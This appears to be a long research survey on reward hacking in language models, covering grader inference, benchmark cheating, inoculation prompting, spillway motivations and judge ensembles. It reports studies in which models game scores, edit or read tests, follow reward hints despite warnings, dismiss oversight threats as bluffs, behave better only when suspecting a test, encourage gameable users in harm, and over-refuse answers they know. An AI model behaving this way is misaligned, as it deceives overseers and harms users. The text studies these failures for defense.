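|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | The instructions mention that a program will check the format of the answers | Leave it out |
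| Readable files | The tests or the grading script are in the model's workspace | Restrict file access |
| Scores during the episode | Each submission returns a list of failed tests | Withhold the results, which also removes useful feedback |
| Knowledge from pretraining | Public papers explain how coding benchmarks use hidden tests | Filter the pretraining data, which is hard to do thoroughly |
| The form of the task | A short puzzle with one checkable answer looks like a benchmark question | Make graded tasks look like ordinary work |

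Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where released models could exploit how their work was scored. In one, the model reads in the prompt which wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will earn the most points. In another, it can open the file that scores its data entry. In a third, customers rate the model's service, and the researchers check whether it withholds the rating link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In most of the settings, every frontier model they tested gamed the scoring at least some of the time.

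They also compared four pairs of open-weight models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the scoring more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The increase averaged 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings, perhaps because many of the training environments involved code. The trained models also wrote more about what would score well, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models thought about it more or only put more of those thoughts into words.

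*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would look for grading criteria that they weren't supposed to see. In one task, the agent draws a picture for a competition, and a configuration file reveals where the judges keep their rubric. Reading the rubric is the clearest form of cheating in this task. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in every episode and Claude Fable 5.1 in 90% of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Astra did cheat on other tasks, and its average cheating rate across the benchmark's ten categories was 47%.

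### What remains when the explicit channels close

Even if developers remove the prompt text, files and feedback that reveal the grader, a policy can still infer a lot about it from the task itself. Developers choose graders to suit tasks, such as tests for programs and model judges for essays, so what the policy reads nearly always carries some information about which grader will score its work. Inferring the grader is useless only if what the policy reads never changes which behavior has the highest expected reward.

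A policy can also combine weak cues. In the earlier two-grader illustration, a policy that identified its grader with accuracy q earned 0.25 + 0.75q, and one that ignored the grader earned 0.65. Suppose a policy has three independent cues, such as the topic, the wording of the request and the layout of the project, and each correctly indicates the grader 70% of the time. Using one cue, the policy earns 0.775. If it follows the majority of the three, it identifies the grader 78.4% of the time and earns about 0.84. If the developers notice and remove one cue, the policy still earns 0.775, well above 0.65.

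Real models make such inferences. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers that their instructions never mentioned. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists reasoning about hidden tests among reward-hacking behaviors on software tasks. In one transcript from late in o3's capabilities training, which OpenAI published with its metagaming study, the model guessed that another language model might score how believable its answer was, or that the grader might look for certain keywords.

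The model probably got some of these ideas from pretraining. In five alignment tests that OpenAI examined closely, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research publishes a lot on those subjects, and the model seems to use its name as a loose label for them.

A model can also guess wrong about its grader. For example, it may correctly recognize an alignment test but conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. Hiding a grader can therefore make the model's guesses less accurate without stopping it from guessing. Wrong guesses lower the model's reward during training, so updates can correct them or discourage guessing, but these updates stop when training ends.

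### A metadata field that contradicts the user

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a 2026 post about o3's training, describes a very small experiment that shows how strongly a model can respond to a visible cue. The model should return an even number, but a stray metadata field hints that odd numbers earn reward. The transcript in which o3 gave an even number to a user who wanted an odd one comes from the same setup with odd and even swapped.

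The researchers built this environment because their first explanation of o3's behavior had failed. They had assumed that when the model began to remark on alignment tests, it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real, but it often identified a test correctly, kept reasoning at length and then chose the misaligned action anyway. A request for a number raises no question of whether the scenario is real, and the researchers can easily change the prompt one line at a time.

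They compared an early checkpoint from capabilities training, a late one and the released o3. The wording of the instructions had a large effect, but the late checkpoint consistently followed the hint more often than the other two.

The model might have followed the hint just because it was conspicuous. The effect of the field's name makes this unlikely. The model didn't follow the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", which suggest a number to keep low. Over training, it increasingly followed hints about a "score" or a "grade". It therefore responded to what the field meant. (It also ignored the hint when the field was called "evaluation", which is harder to explain because an evaluation can be good or bad.)

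The researchers then wrote the hint in an obscure, notoriously hard-to-read programming language. By the end of capabilities training, the model could decode the hint entirely in its chain of thought, and it still followed it. Making a grader's criteria hard to read is therefore a weak defense against a capable model inclined to look for them.

Simple confusion about the task doesn't explain the behavior either. The researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want the model to do it, but the late checkpoint still followed the hint in some attempts.

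The prompts also stated an audit rate, the percentage of responses that someone must check for compliance with the user's instructions. This rate somewhat affected the model's behavior, but the model sometimes followed the hint even when discovery was almost certain. In another version, the prompt said that a human would read the model's reasoning after any violation. The model still followed the hint in some attempts, and in some of those it concluded that the warning was a bluff, for instance because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

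According to the post, these results are hard to interpret. If the prompt says that an odd number will lead to shutdown, the model may not act as if this were true. It considers nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, often several times. The experiment measures which reading it leans toward and how this changes between checkpoints. A model would also follow the hint if it took the metadata as a better guide to the developers' wishes than the request itself. The contrastive experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they don't rely on the prompt.

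In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers wrote that the results leave open what kind of reward-seeker the model was: "we can't tell what it is". A commenter thought that a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for such a small reward, so the model was probably close to one that just wants reward on the current episode. The researcher replied that capabilities training had put little pressure on the model to look aligned. Minor misbehavior also rarely leads a company to retrain a model heavily, so even a schemer might see little risk in following the hint.

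### Changing access to the tests

Other experiments change how much of their tests coding agents can see. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. Agents were instructed to follow the specification but could pass only by violating it, so the pass rate measures cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software tasks in one version of the benchmark and 76% in another.

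Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests. This was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

The near-zero rate is weak evidence of what the agents were aiming at. To pass an altered test, an agent must contradict the specification in a specific way, which it can hardly guess without seeing the test. With the tests hidden, even an agent that cared only about passing would have scored close to zero.

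Feedback had a smaller effect. When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on one altered version rose from 33% to 38%. An agent can use the same feedback to learn what is wrong with its program and what the grader will accept.

Instructions made a large difference for some models. On a set of shorter programming problems, Zhong and colleagues compared a loose prompt with one that told the model to stop and report any flawed test. The stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The models could see the tests with both prompts, so their cheating rates depended on more than what they knew about the grader.

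Restricting agents' access to the grader's files doesn't always make them worse at their tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave agents multi-step data and programming tasks in which they could come across files meant only for the grader. A set of changes that included removing access to such files cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without lowering task success. In one episode, o3 had copied its answer from the grader's files, but without them it solved the task honestly.

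The two benchmarks probably differ because tests describe what a program should do. Hiding them removes information about the task as well as the grader, whereas Thaman's tasks didn't require the grader's private files. Developers can therefore hide answer keys and scoring code with little downside, but hiding tests involves a trade-off.

Both benchmarks change what finished models can see, so they can't show how visibility during training affects what a model learns. A model trained with visible tests might learn to read them and try to pass them. With hidden tests, it might learn to follow the specification or get better at guessing what hidden tests usually check. To find out, researchers would need to train the same model both ways and give both versions the contrastive test.

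### Raters that a model can recognize

An older experiment did train models with graders they could tell apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Some users, whom the researchers call "gameable", give good ratings when the chatbot encourages them, and the others give good ratings for sound advice. Each user's background contains hints about which kind they are.

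Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behavior while still giving appropriate advice to the rest. It gave different answers to two users who differed only in their character traits. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe gameable users as gullible, so the model could learn to use other differences between users.

It pays to recognize such a rare rater only if the cue is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a cue appears for 95% of gameable users and 1% of the others. When the policy sees the cue, the probability that the user is gameable is

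(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.66.

If encouraging a gameable user gains as much reward as encouraging anyone else loses, following this cue gains the model reward. If the cue also appeared for 5% of the other users, the probability that a user with the cue is gameable would fall to about 0.28, and following it would lose reward. In the experiment, another language model wrote the backgrounds to imply one kind of user or the other, so the cues were probably clearer than cues in most real conversations.

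Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, presumably because the benchmark questions contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behavior.

The model could have learned to encourage users who sound dependent without representing its raters at all, just as the earlier policy wrote short code whenever it saw a certain settings file. The experiment still shows that training can tie bad behavior to a small group of recognizable graders.

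Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. It can learn only what works on average across annotators. Annotators who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because their messages give information about them. Ordinary annotation resembles the earlier case of varied graders that a policy can't tell apart, although the model can still exploit any weakness most annotators share.

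### Alignment training on a model that thinks about graders

A grader that rewards good behavior can create a similar problem, because a model may learn to behave well mainly when it recognizes a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study of training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. According to OpenAI's summary, the released o3's suspicion that it was in an alignment test changed how often it misbehaved.

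In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers says the 2025 study showed that some of the improvement from alignment training came from a model learning to behave well when it suspected it was being tested. That part of the improvement should not carry over to situations where the model doesn't suspect a test. To show that more awareness of being tested makes alignment training generalize worse, researchers would also need to compare models that start the training with different levels of awareness.

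OpenAI suggests that a model that already reasons about what its environment rewards could get through alignment training by using that reasoning instead of thinking about what benefits the user. When it guesses wrong about what is rewarded, a small adjustment to its guess may be easier to learn than a new motive. The late o3 checkpoint could have done this, because before any alignment training it reasoned explicitly about reward in the kind of environments that the 2025 study used for its anti-scheming training.

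This possibility also makes the released o3's lower rate of following the metadata hint harder to interpret. Safety training may have weakened the model's tendency to pursue reward, or the model may have learned that a hint like this is probably a trap. The researcher thinks the second explanation probably accounts for much of the difference, because o3 writes at length about alignment tests when it ignores the hint. But nobody had yet tested this by changing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changed.

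A model that behaves well only because it expects to be monitored may behave badly after release if it thinks nobody is monitoring it. OpenAI gives the example of a setting with sensitive data, where a model might conclude that nobody is likely to record its actions.

However, models that suspect a test don't always behave better. Phan and colleagues found that agents did not cheat less when they voiced suspicion that the task was testing their honesty. The study did not vary suspicion experimentally, so perhaps the most obvious opportunities to cheat led to both suspicion and cheating. The finding is still consistent with the behavior of the late o3 checkpoint, which often recognized an alignment test and misbehaved anyway.

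### Graders that are hard to guess

Developers might instead accept that a policy will guess what its grader rewards, and try to make good-faith work the most plausible guess. For example, a training task could begin in the middle of a real user's coding session, and a model judge could score the work against a long rubric that covers correctness, clarity and how well the result serves the user. The policy can't easily tell what the rubric contains, or even that the session is graded, so the easiest way to score well may be to do what a reasonable user would want. If companies already train on tasks like this, it would help explain why some programmers find that models behave better in ordinary sessions than on tasks that look like benchmarks.

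Varying the judges should favor good-faith work when the model can't reliably guess which judge it has. Suppose good-faith work earns 0.8 from every judge, while catering to one judge's peculiar taste earns 1.0 from that judge and 0.6 from any other. If the model guesses its judge correctly with probability q, catering earns 0.6 + 0.4q on average, which is more than 0.8 only if q is above one half. With ten equally likely judges and no cues, q is 0.1 and catering earns 0.64, so good-faith work is the better policy.

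But if all ten judges share a weakness, such as a preference for confident prose, and catering to it always earns 1.0, the policy doesn't need to identify its judge. More judges help only if their mistakes differ, and a rubric with many criteria can still omit something important.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's score under a rubric, but judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model's answers. Applying the rubric more accurately reduced this preference but did not remove it. According to the paper, a model can satisfy every listed criterion while losing qualities the rubric omits, such as factual precision or conciseness. A model can learn to do this without reading the rubric or guessing what it contains, because the training updates strengthen whatever scores well.

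Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used a model judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In a task where the booking tool was broken, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to lie that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Even if a complex grader has no exploitable flaw, the model may still be trying to satisfy it. The model can guess that the grader probably rewards whatever the user wants, and do good work for that reason. By the definition Højmark and colleagues use, this is still reward-seeking. The model's behavior could change as soon as it found a more specific clue, such as a metadata field naming a different preference. The late o3 checkpoint would probably have looked for such clues, since one of the researchers says nearly any interaction led it to reason at great length about what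 its environment was really about.

A hard-to-guess grader removes the advantage of reward-seeking but doesn't penalize it. In the equations from *Physics of RL*, training doesn't change the tendency to seek reward if reward-seeking and the alternative earn the same reward. Complex graders should therefore help most if developers use them early, before simpler environments have trained the policy to reason about its grader. If they come later, the policy can continue to do so and still get full reward.

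## Telling the model what is rewarded

Developers can tell the model how its work will be scored instead of making the grader hard to guess. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of any list, but the training environment tests the function on only one list. The model can pass by writing a function that always returns that list's median. If the prompt contains only the user's request, the model earns reward for disobeying it, but if the prompt adds that only the visible test counts in this exercise, the same function follows the instructions.

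Reward makes the hack more common with or without the added sentence, but the sentence is meant to change what else the model learns. Without it, training may strengthen a tendency to put the grader above the user. When the sentence is included, a model that follows its instructions already earns full reward, so training doesn't push it to stop following them.

Developers can tell the model only about the grader flaws they know of. A blanket permission, such as an instruction to pass the tests by any means, also covers flaws that nobody has noticed. But the model then practices working out what the grader will accept, which is the same skill a reward-seeker needs. Permission might still affect when and why the model uses this skill.

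### The same outputs with a different explanation

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits an experiment that shows how much the explanation can matter. Betley and other researchers had finetuned models to give users insecure code without warning them. The models then misbehaved on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, the same code didn't produce broad misalignment in their tests.

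In October 2025, two groups independently turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then removed it when they tested the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) finetuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on coding solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test. For some models, they added an instruction to the training prompts, such as one to write code that works only on that test and fails on all other inputs. These models hacked less and wrote correct solutions more often than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, probably because the hacked examples still taught them Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such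 as one not to write C#, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction works by making the unwanted behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Suppose training raises a model's hacking rate from 1% of attempts to 99%, an increase of about 9.2 in log-odds. If an instruction already makes the model hack in 90% of attempts, reaching 99% takes an increase of only 2.4. Training then has less to change, so less carries over to prompts without the instruction.

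The evidence broadly fits this explanation. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training usually prevented more of it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases, and in the fifth, the original model didn't follow the instructions at all. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a certain character speaks Spanish, then finetuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. Telling the model during finetuning that it was that character kept it from learning to speak Spanish in general, about as well as explicitly telling it to speak Spanish did. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character who wrote in capitals.

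Inoculation can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a task that taught a model to agree with users, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Their preliminary experiments suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

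Both groups trained on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, where a model has to find hacks for itself, permission may encourage it to look.

### Anthropic's production experiment

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) tested the method in realistic reinforcement learning. The models reasoned before answering, and training reinforced this reasoning, although the grader received only the final answer. Models that learned to hack also became misaligned outside the tasks where they learned it.

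Ordinary safety training, which used human feedback on chat-like prompts, only partly fixed this. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps.

Inoculation prompting reduced the misaligned generalization by 75% to 90%. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which develops a related method, reports that the benefit appeared even when the models still learned to hack, so the hacks can't fully explain the wider misbehavior. According to Anthropic, pretraining teaches models to associate cheating with other bad behavior, and permission to cheat interrupts this association. The company said it had begun using inoculation prompting to train Claude.

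The timing of the permission also mattered. In the successful runs, it was in the prompt both when the model wrote its attempts and when the algorithm updated the weights. Anthropic also finetuned a model on finished episodes whose prompts had been rewritten to say that hacking was okay. This model was still misaligned, especially on agentic tests. This may be because an attempt written without permission can still read like the work of a model that knows it is cheating.

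Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) points out that even the successful version left some misalignment, and that the models still hacked at test time. The essay adds that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with inoculation, still hacks on impossible tasks. Researchers outside Anthropic can study the problem using the code, data and model checkpoints from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up done at the UK AI Security Institute.

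These figures measure misalignment, not reward-seeking. An inoculated model might be kinder and more honest and still follow its grader just as closely. The contrastive test with opposite beliefs could show whether permission reduces reward-seeking.

### Discouraging a hack, then training as if it were permitted

Giving a model permission to hack can make it hack more often during training. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues try to avoid this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) by having the model write an attempt under one prompt and then training it on that attempt under a different prompt.

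| Method | Prompt when the model writes its attempt | Prompt when training updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Makes the normal request | Makes the normal request |
| Inoculation, as Anthropic used it | Permits hacking | Permits hacking |
| Recontextualization | Discourages hacking | Permits hacking |

The first prompt should reduce hacking. If the model hacks anyway and earns reward, the second prompt keeps training from reinforcing the hack as disobedience. Azarbal and colleagues report that using the two prompts this way prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehavior: tailoring chat answers to the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality, writing special cases to pass incorrect tests, overwriting evaluation functions, and flattering users.

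The method resembles Anthropic's unsuccessful attempt to rewrite prompts after the model had responded, although Anthropic didn't start from responses written under a warning. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks changing the prompt after the model has responded probably inoculates less well. A company that trains on real users' conversations may have to do it that way, because it can't always rerun a conversation with a different prompt.

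### When permission becomes a trigger

If a model learns to associate a behavior with a certain prompt, similar prompts may bring the behavior back. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They found it in models that appeared safe, including those trained to write insecure code for classes. One version of GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts, like those in training, mentioned preparing materials for a class. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

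In their most striking example, the researchers finetuned a model on a small set of answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, mixed with ordinary data. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of responses when the question used the same unusual format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Nine of them mostly or entirely stopped claiming to be Hitler when the instruction was absent, but they made the claim almost every time when it was restored. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the claim back at substantial rates. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some of the models but produced the claim in 90% of responses from others.

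*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with a method that uses an invented word to mark the special setting. Every test prompt containing this word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the original instruction often did too.

The danger was smaller when training was more like Anthropic's. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. Repeating the instruction later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when the model had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% when another model had written them. With self-written answers, similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered any observable misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the original instruction was 3.1% when the training answers included reasoning and 6.3% when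 the researchers removed it. The reasoning may help by explaining that the user asked for a wrong answer.

Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works better against reward hacking than against insecure code or a Nazi persona because pretraining associates reward hacking less strongly with evil. They didn't test reinforcement learning, so they can't say how much conditional misalignment Anthropic's method leaves. Still, a programmer may innocently tell an agent to "just make the tests pass", which resembles an inoculation prompt, so tests of an inoculated model should include requests like this.

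### Making the description trustworthy

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen proposes that developers give models honest information about the reward function, at least in a "trusted" section of the prompt. The essay on spillways suggests limiting such a section to literally true statements, since many training scenarios are fictional. An ordinary statement in the prompt may not be enough, because the late o3 checkpoint sometimes dismissed a warning about human review as a bluff.

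If a reward-seeking model trusts what developers say is rewarded, they can redirect it without further training. For example, they could tell it that experts will check its safety research for hidden errors, not just judge whether the summary is convincing. The model then has a reason to look for those errors. Mallen thinks lying about what is rewarded would eventually fail, because models that learn during deployment would probably find out and stop trusting later descriptions.

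Honest descriptions of what is rewarded can also teach a model to pursue what its grader rewards. The essay on spillways suggests that developers occasionally change the reward rule, perhaps even reverse it, and announce the change in the trusted section, so that a model must read that section to earn full reward. The proposal deliberately makes the grader both varied and highly visible so that the model's pursuit of reward will respond to what developers tell it.

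Mallen also recommends combining inoculation with a smaller amount of training without an inoculation prompt, using the graders that developers trust most. Otherwise, developers have to hope that a model that has always had permission to hack will behave well without that permission.

The value-of-information calculation also suggests a benefit from including well-graded tasks whose prompts don't permit hacking. If every training prompt permits hacking, the permission carries no information, and a policy that ignores it and always hacks earns just as much as one that reads it. Suppose instead that 90% of prompts permit hacking, and hacking on those tasks always earns 1.0. The other 10% give no permission, and a good grader gives 0 to a hack and 0.8 to honest work. Always hacking then earns 0.90 on average, while hacking only with permission earns 0.98, so the policy gains 0.08 by paying attention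 to the permission. The two kinds of task should look alike in other respects, or the model might learn to recognize the well-graded ones without reading the permission.

Mallen thinks inoculation could also carry a more serious risk, which is that it prevents ordinary reward-seeking but causes scheming. Developers give the model permission to hack so that flawed training doesn't weaken its tendency to follow instructions. A schemer might reason in much the same way and cooperate with its graders so that training doesn't change its own goals, which is called goal-guarding. Mallen worries that inoculation could make this idea salient throughout training. He presents this as a possibility and gives no experimental evidence that it happens.

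### Giving reward-seeking a safer form

Developers may fail to prevent reward-seeking altogether, so Anders Woodruff and Mallen propose choosing in advance what form it should take. Their essay compares this to a spillway, the channel that releases excess water safely from a dam. Before reinforcement learning, developers would give the model a desire to score well on its current task, as defined by the scoring rule the developers describe. If a flawed grader later rewards hacking, training might strengthen this relatively harmless desire instead of a desire for power.

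The desire should be easy to satisfy. During training, a model that can't write a working script might end the program early with an exit code that the tests wrongly count as success. In deployment, the developers would truthfully promise it the maximum score whatever it does, perhaps on the condition that it doesn't behave dangerously. Woodruff and Mallen call this satiation. Ending the program early would then gain the model nothing, and it could try to fix the script and tell the user if it failed.

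For this to work, the model has to believe the promise, and its desire for reward has to stay limited to the current task. It should also ignore rewards offered by anyone but its developers. Most importantly, it still needs some wish to help, because a model that wanted only a high score would have no reason to do good work once it had one. It is unclear whether such a wish would survive training on flawed rewards.

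Satiation also does not prevent hacking that has become a reflex. A model that automatically ends difficult programs early would keep doing so even if told that its score was guaranteed. The proposal therefore works only if hacking is the kind of flexible pursuit that nostalgebraist distinguished from habit.

Woodruff and Mallen list several other costs:

- Talking about scores may lead the model to hack earlier and more often, which could interfere with learning useful skills and create more reflexes.
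- If the model learns that hacking is acceptable in training, its better motives may resist hacking less in deployment.
- Skills learned in pursuit of a score may be harder to use once the score is guaranteed. The model might stop thinking as hard or trying as many times.
- A single, coherent desire for a high score may make the model better at planning, including at undermining human control.
- The desire may compete with inoculation, since training could credit a hack to the wish for a high score instead of to following instructions.

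The first experiments give limited support. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* (2026) reports that the approach can reduce hacking at test time, but only with a warm start (preparatory training). Without one, the model hacked as often at test time as in training. A commenter asked whether the invented documents describing the motivation had contributed anything beyond the warm start, and proposed comparing the two directly.

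### One faulty test, hidden or disclosed

These approaches differ from hiding the grader, as the example of the script that can't pass its tests shows. Suppose the test program counts any script as correct if it exits early with a success code.

| Approach | What happens in training | Outcome it is meant to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the test program | The model can't read how the script passes or fails | The model finds the flaw and learns to exploit it | It guesses the flaw or stumbles on it |
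| Permit hacking in the prompt | The model may end the script early, with permission | It learns to hack against instructions, and becomes misaligned more broadly | It ignores the permission, or a similar prompt later triggers the behavior |
| Use a spillway motivation | The model may end the script early to get a high score | Hacking strengthens a more dangerous motive or continues in deployment | The hack becomes a reflex, or the promise of a full score doesn't satisfy the model |

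Developers hide the grader to keep the hack from earning reward, whereas they use disclosure to limit what the model learns from hacks that do earn reward. If the developers know about this flaw, they should fix the test program. Permission is more useful for flaws they haven't found, and they can give it without revealing where the tests are or what they contain.

A company could therefore hide its test program and still tell the model that exploiting any remaining flaw is acceptable. But if it tells the model that only the score matters, the model has a good reason to guess what the hidden tests check. The company might avoid some of this by giving a narrower permission that asks the model to attempt the task properly first and to say when it has used a shortcut. It would then have to make sure that the grader doesn't reward concealing a shortcut more than admitting it.

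## Held-out and randomized evaluators

A company may hide its test program from a model but still train the model on the results. These hidden tests shape the model just as visible ones do, because each pass or fail changes its weights. Randomized grading also trains the model, whichever grader or checks are picked. Hidden and randomized graders therefore change which behavior earns reward, while a held-out evaluator affects the model only if someone acts on its findings.

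### Ten graders and one exploit

In a hypothetical example, ten equally common graders score a set of programming tasks, and honest work earns an average of 0.6 from each. An exploit, such as printing a fake report that all tests passed, earns 1 from the three graders that rely on the report and 0 from the seven that run the program.

If chance picks the grader and nothing reveals the draw, a policy that always uses the exploit earns

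(0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3.

This is half of what honest work earns, so training discourages the exploit. If the policy can tell which grader it faces, it can use the exploit on the three graders that it fools and work honestly for the other seven. It then earns

(0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.72,

which is more than honest work earns. Random grading therefore protects against this exploit only while the draw stays hidden.

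On very hard tasks, even a hidden draw doesn't help. Suppose honest work succeeds so rarely that it earns only 0.05.

| Policy | Reward if honest work earns 0.6 | Reward if honest work earns 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Always works honestly | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Always uses the exploit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Uses the exploit only on graders that it fools | 0.72 | 0.335 |

When the policy can't see which grader was drawn, the exploit earns more on average than honest work if the share of graders it fools is larger than the reward for honest work. On the hard tasks, a policy gains 0.25 by always using the exploit and only another 0.035 by identifying the grader. These tasks therefore mainly reward hacking regardless of the grader, while the easier tasks reward it only if the policy can identify the grader.

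Developers could change this by giving partial credit for admitting failure. If an honest "I couldn't solve this" earned 0.4 from every grader, it would beat the exploit's 0.3. But the policy might then give up on any task it could solve less than 40% of the time.

### Averaging, worst-case scoring and rotation

Developers with several judges can average their scores, use only the lowest score, or rotate the judges by drawing one at random for each attempt. Averaging and hidden rotation give the same expected reward, which is 0.3 for the exploit. Rotation needs only one judge per attempt, but the rewards are noisier, and a leak can reveal which judge was drawn. With averaging, there is no draw to guess because the same judges score every attempt.

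Using the lowest score is stricter. The exploit earns 0 because at least one judge always catches it. Honest work still earns 0.6 if the judges agree about which attempts are good. But if each judge independently rejects 40% of honest attempts, all ten accept only about 0.6% of them (0.6¹⁰). *ZeroGUI*, a system that trains agents to operate computer screens, uses a milder version of this rule. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), ZeroGUI queries a judge several times about screenshots of an episode and counts a success only if all the answers agree, which greatly reduces false successes.

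Researchers first studied these methods with learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that as a policy optimizes against such a model, its score from a better "gold" evaluator rises and then falls. In 2023, Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles, which combine several reward models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarizes this work as showing that ensembles often reduced overoptimization, especially when their members already differed before they were finetuned as reward models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies could still exploit errors shared by every member.

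Afrin and Shihab express the limit mathematically. Suppose each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

If ten judges have independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average error is 0.1σ². If the correlation between each pair of judges' errors is 0.5, the variance is 0.55σ², about the same as with 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never reduce the variance below that of two independent judges.

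Averaging, lowest-score grading and rotation therefore all fail to correct an error that every judge shares, like the preference for confident prose in the earlier example. The judges also agree with one another, so nothing looks wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates confident prose by the same amount, their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give if confident prose really were that much better. Developers need some outside measure of quality to tell the difference.

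### A blind spot that a jury kept

Judges can also share a tendency to reject good work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a rejected answer earned 0. They used models of similar size as judges and made these judges strict so that the trained models would learn to abstain.

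The strict judges doubted many correct answers about former states, such as the capital of Yugoslavia. After training with one of these judges, Llama refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously answered correctly, although none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased the knowledge.

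Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different developers and found that when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. When a majority vote of five judges supplied the reward, the two trained models still refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name before training.

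The 750 training questions included only 12 that asked for the capital of a former state and that Llama already answered correctly. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, changing the verdicts on those 12 from acceptance to rejection raised Llama's refusal rate on new questions of this kind from 5% to 90%.

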